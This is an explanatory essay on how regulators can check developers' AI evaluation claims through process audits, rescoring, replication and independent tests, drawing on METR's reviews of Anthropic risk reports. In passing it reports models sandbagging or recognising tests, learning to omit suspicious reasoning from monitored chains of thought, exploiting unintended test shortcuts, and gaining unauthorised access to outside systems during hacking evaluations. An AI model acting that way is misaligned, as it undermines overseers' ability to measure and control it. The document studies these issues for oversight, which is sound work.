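# Checking a developer's AI evaluations: auditing the process or rerunning the tests

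## What do developers report about their own AI evaluations, and how can it be checked?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, with a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them, and a rule for scoring the results. Developers use evaluations to compare and advertise models. They also use them to look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or designing biological weapons, and to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards before release. Governments increasingly rely on the results, which come mostly from the developers themselves. For example, Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

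A regulator can check such results by examining how the developer tested the model or by testing the model again. These methods catch different mistakes because many things go into a single reported number.

### What goes into one number

Suppose a developer reports that its new model solved 12 of 60 hard hacking tasks, or 20%. Its own rules require stronger safeguards at 25%, so it concludes that it can release the model without them. Real reports make similar claims, and the closest match is Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges and crossed an early-warning threshold, but Google judged that it had not reached the "critical capability level" at which severe harm becomes more likely without safeguards.

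The "model" in such a claim is one checkpoint, which is one of the many versions a developer saves during training. Checkpoints do not all behave alike, because only some have been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier checkpoint without that training because refusals were lowering the scores.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Google's scaffold prompts the model to plan, and lets it run commands and search the web. Small changes to a scaffold can change scores. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 had a mean score of 11.80 out of 16 when it worked without interruption until it stopped, and 12.61 when the software told it to keep trying whenever it stopped early.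 Using better prompts, better tools or extra training to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing, lists scaffold design among the extra complications of testing AI agents, along with the agent's reliability and the set-up of the sealed-off environment where it works.

Reported results also depend on how the developer scores the test. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is reasonable because a real attacker can also try again, but it makes the result depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 tries and a 98% chance in 200. The treatment of refusals also affects scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model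 scored 48.44% on a laboratory troubleshooting test, or 63.46% after an adjustment for the questions it refused.

The imaginary developer's 60 tasks are a small sample of all the hard hacking tasks it could have set, so the 20% is an estimate, with a 95% interval from about 12% to about 32%. If the 60 tasks resemble a random draw from a large pool of similar tasks, intervals built this way will contain the model's true success rate on the whole pool about 95 times in 100. The 25% threshold lies well inside the interval. A model that could solve exactly a quarter of the pool would still solve 12 or fewer of 60 random tasks nearly one time in four. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model is below the threshold, and three more solved tasks would have put it at 25%.

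It is unclear how seriously to take the idea of a larger pool of questions. A February 2026 publication from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes performance on the fixed list of questions from performance on the wider pool, which it calls "generalized accuracy". It shows how to estimate generalized accuracy with results from 22 models on three benchmarks. But even a perfect uncertainty interval accounts only for chance, so it would be no wider if the scaffold was poorly built or the tasks had nothing to do with real attacks.

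A threshold is the result at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. It usually comes from the developer's safety framework, its published rules for testing its models and acting on the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm of the Forum, an industry body, has published such a framework. Setting a threshold takes judgement. For three new biology tests, OpenAI wrote that setting even an "indicative" threshold "is difficult", and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, advises evaluators to fix the threshold before they run the test. If a developer sees a result of 20% and then sets the threshold at 25%, it learns very little from the comparison.

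### What the public sees

Developers report their evaluations in documents called model cards or system cards, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) collectively calls "model reports". A typical report describes the tests, gives the scores beside those of earlier models, and states whether the model has reached any threshold. These reports can be long, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages.

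Readers rarely get the transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during a test, though these can affect how a result is scored. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven challenges, but on two of them it found a shortcut that the test's designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved. That was the cautious choice, but outsiders have to trust the experts' reading of the transcripts.

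*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, on how much they disclosed in several categories, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 1.15 for how they tested it, 0.35 for the evaluators' access to the model and their resources, and 0.15 for integrity, meaning who selected and paid the evaluators. Because the scores measure disclosure, a report could score well and still describe a bad test. The sample ends in February 2025, before the very long system cards of 2026.

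There is also no settled standard for judging these reports. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance and described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### How the number can be wrong

The most common fault is bad execution, such as a tool in the scaffold crashing, a time limit that is too short, or a scoring script that rejects correct answers. Some of these mistakes reach publication. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 it revised the model's scores on a set of health evaluations because of a misconfiguration. The company also found that the public grader for one hacking benchmark could not reliably trace an attack to the flaw behind it, which capped scores. Descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card*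 (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained only on the public training questions of a reasoning benchmark. It had also trained on the public test questions, though the scores came from a separate set that it had not used in training. In each case the developer published the correction itself.

A test can also run without errors and still fail to measure the danger. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some checkpoints inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that each set of five candidates held exactly one right answer. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of old flaws inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to break in using the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. Anthropic plans to drop a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening because it doubts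 that high scores mean the designs would work in a laboratory. The imaginary developer's 60 tasks could have any of these problems, which could make the 20% too high or too low.

Weak elicitation lowers the score, so it is the most worrying fault when the claim is that a model is *not* dangerous. If the scaffold is poor or the model gets too few attempts, a score of 20% is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of what the model can do. The same is true if the model recognises the test (evaluation awareness) or deliberately underperforms on it (sandbagging).

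Selective reporting needs no false statement at all. The developer might have run the 60 tasks three times, with 12, 16 and 17 solved, and published the first run. Or it might have tested a different checkpoint from the one it released. Google ran its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations on "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. It then did limited extra testing on the final version and found no sign that it needed to repeat the full set. That is a reasonable inference, but a reader who wants to know about the released model should notice that it is one. (The hacking score does come from the final version.)

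Someone could also invent the data by editing a log or reporting a run that never took place, and readers could not detect this from the published percentage alone.

A developer's conclusion may not follow from its results, even when every number is right. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that results from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often looked strong, but that the companies usually did not explain why those results indicated safety. Google's explanation of Gemini 3 Pro's 11 out of 12 is thin. It judged the model to be still below the critical level based on preliminary results from 13 newer challenges that simulate full attacks, none of which the model completed from start to finish, and said it hoped to report more detail later. Developers' conclusions are not always reassuring, though. OpenAI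 states in its card that Astra meets the company's highest threshold for hacking ability.

### Two kinds of check

Bogen notes that people often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, but the differences matter to a regulator deciding what to ask for.

A process audit checks how a developer designed, ran, recorded and used its evaluations, without producing new test results. An auditor checking the 12-out-of-60 claim might read the test plan, count the runs in the log and ask who approved the release. A rerun is any check that does produce new results. In a replication, the checker runs the developer's own 60 tasks again. In an independent test, the checker uses its own tasks and methods to see whether the developer's claim still holds. A spot check reruns only a sample of the reported results. The regulator's staff can do any of this work, or the regulator can hire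 a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or reviews a developer's testing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides the work more finely. It describes four kinds of outside assessment that bear on a developer's claims:

| Forum's term | What the assessor does | Limits the Forum names | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication testing | Runs key evaluations again, often those with surprising results or results close to a threshold | Needs a near-identical model and full documentation; models vary from run to run | Rerun (replication) |
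| Methodology review | Examines whether the test measures the ability in question | Cannot catch implementation errors | Process audit |
| Holistic review | Traces the argument from the results to the safety conclusion | Relies on documents, which show the intended design and not the system in operation | Process audit |
| Robustness assessment | Applies the assessor's own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards | Assessors' methods vary in quality, and experts are scarce | Rerun (independent test) |

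The Forum groups replication with the two reviews, under the heading "confirmation", because all three stay within the developer's own framework. If checks are sorted by whether they produce new numbers, replication belongs with robustness assessment instead. The Forum's two reviews do not exactly match a process audit, because neither centres on the raw records. A process auditor can open the logs and transcripts and find some of the execution errors that a review of the test's design would miss.

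The Forum's members are the companies that build the models, and its scheme reflects their position. Developers bring in assessors when they think it useful, assessors receive the minimum information necessary, and outside work complements internal safety processes without replacing them. The scheme does not cover regulatory compliance assessments. Its categories are still useful to a regulator, and the Forum is frank about their limits, but a regulator would have to decide for itself who chooses the claims to check and how much assessors can see.

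Faced with the 12 out of 60, a regulator might want to know four things:

- whether the developer ran the test as described, with the tasks, checkpoint, scaffold and number of attempts that it reported;
- whether the number is right, so that a competent outsider who ran the same test would also get something near 20%;
- whether the test was a good one, close enough to real attacks, and with strong enough elicitation, for a failure to mean something;
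- whether the model is safe enough, which depends as well on who will have access to it, what safeguards surround it and how much risk the public should have to bear.

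## How does an audit of the evaluation process work?

There is no standard procedure for auditing an AI evaluation, but most of the method can be borrowed from financial auditors, who have long checked companies' reported figures against their records. The auditor starts from a published claim, traces it back to the underlying records, and judges whether they support the company's conclusion. For example, an auditor could check the imaginary developer's report that its model solved 12 of 60 hacking tasks, which put the score below the developer's 25% threshold.

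### From the published number to the raw logs

The auditor begins by writing down exactly what the developer claims. "The model solved 20% of the tasks, so we can release it" contains several claims: that the model properly attempted all 60 tasks, that it solved 12, that the tested checkpoint matches the one being released, and that 25% is a sensible release threshold. The auditor and developer should agree on this list before anyone examines the records. Otherwise the developer can switch to a slightly different claim whenever a record contradicts the original.

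Real claims are often harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify, so talk of "auditing" may be premature. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does divide its argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, into eight numbered claims. But one of them is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which no log entry could prove or disprove.

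Next the auditor asks for records: the test plan with its edit history, the identifier of the checkpoint, the code of the scaffold and the scoring script, the log of every run, the transcripts, and the messages or minutes in which staff decided that the result was good enough. The request should cover all records from a given period, because a developer that hands over only the runs behind the published number has already chosen which runs the auditor sees. Original files are also better than a spreadsheet prepared for the auditor.

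The auditor then traces results in both directions between the report and the logs. Starting from the published 12, the auditor finds the 12 log entries and opens them to see whether the model really solved those tasks, which catches invented or inflated results. Starting from the logs, the auditor checks that every run appears in the report, which catches omissions.

In the imaginary developer's logs, 12 of the 60 runs end with the same error message because the tool that the model used to run commands had crashed. The scoring script found no correct answer in these runs and recorded each one as a failure. So the model solved 12 tasks, failed 36, and never got a proper attempt at the other 12. Its score on the runs that finished is 12 of 48, or 25%, which is exactly the threshold.

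The true result may not be 25%, because dropping the crashed runs assumes that the crashes had nothing to do with how well the model was doing. If the tool tended to fail late in long runs, the lost tasks may be ones where the model was making progress. The score on all 60 tasks could have been anything from 20%, if the model would have failed all 12 lost tasks, to 40%, if it would have solved them all. Three successes among the 12 would bring the score to 15 of 60, which meets the threshold, and even a model with a true success rate of 20% would get three or more about 44% of the time. The 95% interval around 12 of 48 is roughly 15% to 39%. An auditor cannot tell from the records which side of the threshold the model falls on, but can tell that the developer had no good grounds for placing it below.

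If the test plan told staff to repeat crashed runs and they scored them instead, the developer broke its own rule. If the plan did not mention crashes, somebody chose how to score them, and the auditor should find out whether that person had already seen the results.

To find unreported runs, the auditor has to look beyond the evaluation team's folders. Job schedulers and cloud bills record how much computing the team used. If the week's bill is three times what the 60 reported runs should cost, the auditor asks why, and may learn that the developer ran the whole set twice more and left out two higher scores. The extra runs may have an innocent explanation, such as trials on an unfinished scaffold, but the developer should have to give it.

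Some faults show up only in the transcripts. For example, the model may have refused the task, written that it looked like a test, or found the answer but put it in a format that the script rejected. An auditor who reads ten of the 60 transcripts at random has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 12 crashed runs. If a subtler fault spoiled only three runs, the chance of including at least one of them would be 43%. It therefore makes sense to also read transcripts that look odd, such as very short runs and near misses.

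### People and decisions

Files rarely show why someone did something, so the auditor also interviews staff. If test runs crashed, for example, the auditor might ask whether anyone noticed and, if so, why nobody repeated them. Interviews are more useful when the auditor talks to engineers without their managers, and before the engineers have seen the company's written answers to the same questions.

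The auditor also needs to know who could overrule the testers. Someone at the company decided that 12 of 60 was low enough, and the auditor should find out whether the people who ran the test could object, whether a manager with a launch date to meet could edit the report, and whether the company has ever delayed a release because of a test result. Good Laboratory Practice, the rules for safety studies on drugs and chemicals, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, both require an organisation to write down who is responsible for what. Written roles help, but an example of the testers' objections changing a decision would be better evidence.

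The auditor's last job is to assess whether the conclusion follows from the results, which takes judgement rather than record-checking. Even if there had been no crashes, the auditor would want the developer to explain why 20% was far enough below the threshold to go ahead, and why it believed its elicitation was strong enough.

### Where an audit becomes a rerun

Financial auditors sort their evidence by how they obtained it. The US standard on audit evidence, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, includes the six kinds below. Applying them to the hacking test shows how much an auditor can check without running the model.

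| Kind of evidence | In a financial audit | In an audit of the hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asking managers about an unusual sale | Asking engineers why 12 runs ended early |
| Inspection | Reading contracts and invoices | Reading the test plan, logs and transcripts |
| Observation | Watching staff count the stock | Watching the team set up and score a test |
| Confirmation | Asking a bank directly for the company's balance | Asking the cloud provider how many jobs the team ran |
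| Recalculation | Adding up the ledger again | Working out the percentage again from the score for each task |
| Reperformance | Carrying out one of the company's checks again | Running the scoring script, or the model, again |

The standard also lists analytical procedures, in which the auditor compares a figure with what they would expect. If a new model beats its predecessor on every test but one, the auditor should examine the exception closely.

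Inquiry is the weakest kind, and under the standard it does not provide sufficient evidence by itself. Confirmation is stronger because the answer comes from someone outside the company. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard collapsed after €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out to be missing. The *Financial Times* reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had gone more than three years without directly asking a Singapore bank about money Wirecard claimed to hold there. An AI auditor who accepts the developer's own list of runs without asking the cloud provider takes a similar risk.

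An audit starts to become a rerun when the auditor reperforms parts of the evaluation. Running the scoring script again on the saved transcripts can change the reported number, but it makes sense to count this as auditing because the model produces no new output. Running the model again on the 12 crashed tasks is a rerun, even though they make up only a fifth of the test. It is also the only way to find out whether the model would have solved three of them.

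Outside evaluators often combine an audit of the developer's process with tests of their own. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It then ran a small number of its own tests during ten working days of access to the model. Nearly all the evidence Anthropic supplied about the new model thus came through inquiry or inspection, and METR's tests supplemented it.

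### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The fullest examples of process auditing in AI are METR's reviews of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR mostly read documents and asked questions. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, but sometimes for different reasons.

The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged it very unlikely that the company's models of that summer would take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full text, a draft of its internal review, samples of data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher danger level. METR also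 sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement depended on, asking Anthropic to confirm, for example, that it had not trained the model to hide an ability and that METR's access was good enough to get close to the best performance seen inside the company.

One answer on that checklist may have been wrong. Anthropic's monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training discourages suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out, which makes the monitors less useful. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

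METR was less successful with other checks. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time of publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which Anthropic used to argue that there had been no dramatic jump in ability. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own transcripts, which would have been a rerun. It dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviours in the transcripts did not match the ones the monitors were meant to detect.

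METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of the internal review, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. Some of the answers revealed problems that the report did not mention. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff then did a basic manual check of that 4%, which reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological issues, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. The lower performance was reassuring for this test, but the issues made METR slightly more suspicious that the other experiments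 had uncaught problems.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its testers. Many of Anthropic's tests used artificial scenarios that the model might recognise as tests, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how that affected the model's behaviour.

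The same report included a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. In its March review, METR pointed out that five of the 16 had at first given more worrying answers, and that Anthropic had then followed up with those five. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but accepted that all five had changed their minds.

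Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a different report that relied on the same survey. This time Anthropic shared the questions and details of the follow-ups, and METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", much as the imaginary developer counted its crashed runs as failures. METR had missed this in March, when it read a summary of the survey.

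The survey's wording was also a problem. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so 16 reassuring answers were compatible with a risk of nearly 50%. The introduction told people that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and one heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been available for months without credible reports of it automating a scientific field. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not judge them well. It also lacked the expertise to assess Anthropic's assumption that automation of AI research would come before automation of more obviously dangerous fields.

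In October 2026 METR had much less to work with. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic maintained, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. From the report alone, they could say that the argument was weak, but had little means of finding out how well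 the monitoring worked.

Access improved sharply two weeks later, when Anthropic provided extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. However, the public could check less of the reasoning. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

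### What a careful auditor can still miss

Records can be incomplete even when a company is trying to hand them over. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding any further incidents as serious.

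The outside request for records helped because preparing for it exposed the gap. But an auditor who had asked only for the original 141,000 transcripts could have checked them all without finding the fourth incident. An auditor working at the scale of the second search would also have to use an AI model for most of the reading and check how well it reads. In its March review, METR had recommended using several different models for important scans, with some human review, in case one model misses something or covers for another.

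The same incidents show why documents are a poor guide to what happened. Anthropic had told the models that they were working in a simulation without internet access, and the documentation would have described a sealed environment, but a set-up error had connected the models to the open internet.

An audit can miss faults that produce no error message. The imaginary developer's tool crashed with an error message, which made the fault easy to find. If the tool had instead returned an empty page and reported success, the log would have looked like that of a model that could not solve the task. An auditor reading the transcript might or might not have wondered why so many pages were empty. The reliable way to catch this kind of fault is to rerun the test on a system that the checker built separately.

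A developer can run a poor test correctly, and checking the reported numbers against the logs will not reveal the problem. An auditor who also reviews the method may notice it, as METR did with the survey, but doing so for a hacking or biology test takes expertise in the subject.

### Do audits give false assurance?

Critics worry that the public hears "an independent organisation checked it" and assumes the auditor did far more than it did. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. The article responded to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed outside evaluators in the company with access close to an employee's. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies,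 and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

In March, May and October 2026, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews, and it could edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 tests. There is little sign that it abused these rights. It removed nothing from the May and October reviews, and in March METR reworded one minor point to protect confidential information. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, so people could have noticed if either was never published. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked, and readers could not detect that.

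Financial auditors have faced the same complaint for decades. They usually reply that they offer reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, that a company's managers remain responsible for its accounts, and that the public expects more from an audit than auditors promise, which they call the "expectation gap". METR's practice is a similar reply. It states what access it had and who could redact its work, and in its earlier reviews it rated each major claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and whether METR agreed. Readers of the May review can see that METR agreed with Anthropic but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. METR published one version of that review for the report as Anthropic had written it and another for the corrections it expected. It recommended the original, which still contained the miscounted survey answer. METR has also said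 that it wants future publication reviews to cover only redactions.

This is a good answer to the charge that such audits mislead their readers, but it does less for people who only see a headline saying that METR agrees the risk is low. It also does not answer Gyges's point about authority, because METR can criticise a report but cannot make Anthropic hand over a log or delay a release. A regulator could have those powers and could choose the auditor itself. It would still face Cotra's objection that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Outsiders had to take much of the reasoning in METR's November reviews on trust, even though those reviews had the best access of the series.

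## How does rerunning an evaluation work?

The imaginary developer's logs cannot show whether the model would have solved the 12 tasks that the crashes spoiled. To get more evidence, a checker can rescore the saved transcripts, repeat the developer's test, or give the model a different test.

### Rescoring, replication and independent tests

Rescoring means applying the original scoring rule, or a better one, to existing transcripts, so the checker does not need access to the model. It catches arithmetic errors and scoring scripts that reject correct answers.

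But the reliability of the new score depends on the method used to produce it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four ways of scoring the same 2,160 runs of AI agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Testers often treat the benchmark's own script and an AI judge as interchangeable, but the two reached the same verdict on only 48.8% to 68.3% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. When the AI judge scored runs again, it gave the same verdict at least 96.5% of the time, so it was consistent but not necessarily right.

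Government testers have had similar trouble. NAAIMES, the international network of government testing bodies, has held three joint exercises in which members run the same tests and compare results. In the third, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), people and AI judges both decided whether agents had behaved safely on tasks involving fraud or sensitive information. The AI judges disagreed with the people on 10% to 34% of the French tasks and 25% to 52% of the Hindi ones, depending on the judge and the type of risk. After a follow-up with its Korean counterpart, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) suggested that some disagreements come from differing opinions about the task and its context.

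A replication, ideally with the same checkpoint, scaffold and number of attempts, can show whether the result can be reproduced, how much it varies between runs, and whether the developer's computers caused a fault. Rescoring cannot show any of this because it reuses the original runs, so a crashed run still gets zero.

In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests published models, had to correct its results for two faulty problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grader, so staff regraded the saved answers and gave credit to five model versions. The other problem was worded wrongly, so the saved answers were to the wrong question and Epoch had to run the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Two of them solved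 it.

An independent test can show whether the developer's conclusion holds beyond the developer's own tasks. If the 60 hacking tasks are unlike anything a real attacker faces, a replication will only reproduce a 20% success rate that is irrelevant to real attacks. But disagreements are harder to interpret in an independent test. If the model solves 40% of the checker's tasks, the developer's 20% may still be correct, because the checker's tasks may be easier. A checker who replicates first and then changes one thing at a time has a better chance of finding the cause of the gap.

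### How much access does a checker need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, a checker can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With white-box access, the checker has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can observe the model's internal activity or train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, including code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

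Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss rare failures and ways around the safeguards. They also cannot study the model separately from any filters on its inputs and outputs. A tester with the weights can search for attacks mathematically, and can use fine-tuning (extra training) to look for harmful abilities the model does not normally show. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If the imaginary developer's model fails some hacking tasks because it refuses them, a checker limited to queries may record a low score, while one who can train away the refusals may find a much higher one.

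Some developers have resisted giving deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. They suggest ways to limit leaks, such as software that lets outsiders analyse the weights without copying them, secure research sites, and legal duties like those that bind auditors in other industries.

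The access a checker needs depends on the claim. Someone checking that the model solves 12 of 60 specific tasks needs the tasks, the scaffold and a way to run the same checkpoint, but has little use for the weights. The weights are much more useful to someone checking that the model *cannot* carry out a serious attack.

Replication also needs information that developers rarely publish. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 101,955 published results and reports that nearly all lack the settings needed to run the test again. In the 180 combinations of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outsider had published a result, developers filled in none of the basic fields needed for reproduction, and outsiders filled in 16.6%. Even a crude comparison of developers' and outsiders' results is usually impossible, because 98.2% of all the combinations had results from only one party.

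In early 2024, according to Casper and colleagues, developers were known to have given outside testers only black-box access and limited documents such as model cards. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that access to documents has since widened. Changes in access to the models themselves are harder to tell, partly because reports seldom describe it, as the low access score in the survey by Staufer and colleagues showed. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still thought that exact reproduction might be infeasible where it would expose a company's trade secrets or require infrastructure that the company could not safely share.

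### Setting up the rerun

A checker first has to confirm that the model is the one in the developer's claim. If the developer hands over the weights, the checker can compare their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, with that of the model in the claim. A checker who reaches the model over the internet has to rely on indirect evidence. When Epoch tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, it ran the model on another company's servers for data security and used public benchmarks to check that it did as well there as on DeepSeek's own service. Matching scores are reassuring but do not prove that the models are identical, since checkpoints saved close together in training can score nearly the same.

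The checker can then use the developer's scaffold or build a new one. Using the developer's scaffold means keeping its faults, so the imaginary developer's tool might crash for the checker too. A new scaffold avoids those faults but may be worse in other ways. Ideally, the checker runs at least a few tasks on both.

Replication can go wrong in ways that the scores do not reveal, even when the code and tests are public. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public collection, and compared the answers one by one with the official records. On one benchmark, the same published recipe had selected different questions, so the results were not comparable. On another, the official records for one model family contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. The rerun produced real answers with low but nonzero scores.

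The hardest choice is how much effort to put into elicitation, because there is always something else to try. Seah and colleagues suggest first testing settings on a handful of representative tasks. In their hacking exercise, testers doubled the amount of text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), and got almost no extra successes. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect either. But one of the two models did worse when testers raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random.

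So not every difference in set-up changes the score, but these were only two models, and Seah and colleagues warn that more capable ones might make better use of a larger budget. Epoch raised its own limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running into it. The checker should write down its chosen set-up before seeing any results, so that it cannot keep adjusting the set-up until it gets the score it expected.

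Finally, the checker needs a rule for runs that break. When Epoch tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, errors in Google's service stopped 21 of 290 problems from finishing, even after at least ten retries each. Epoch counted them as wrong, as the imaginary developer did with its crashed runs. But Epoch published the number of lost problems, so readers can work out that dropping those problems would have raised the model's 10% score by only about one point.

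### Is 17 out of 60 different from 12?

Suppose the checker fixes the crashing tool, runs the same 60 tasks on the same checkpoint, and reports that the model solved 17, or 28%, above the 25% threshold.

The usual way to compare two such scores starts by assuming that nothing has changed. The two runs together solved 29 of 120 tasks, or 24.2%. If that were the model's true success rate both times, the gap between two scores on 60 tasks would have a standard error, its typical size by chance, of

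√(0.242 × 0.758 × (1/60 + 1/60)) ≈ 0.078,

or 7.8 percentage points. The observed gap is 8.3 points, so z, the gap divided by its standard error, is about 1.07. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 29% of the time.

Sixty tasks are too few to tell whether the two runs agree. If the true rates were 20% and 28.3%, a checker would need about 410 tasks per run for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few hacking tests are that big. The two in the NAAIMES exercise, Cybench and InterCode, have 40 and 79 tasks.

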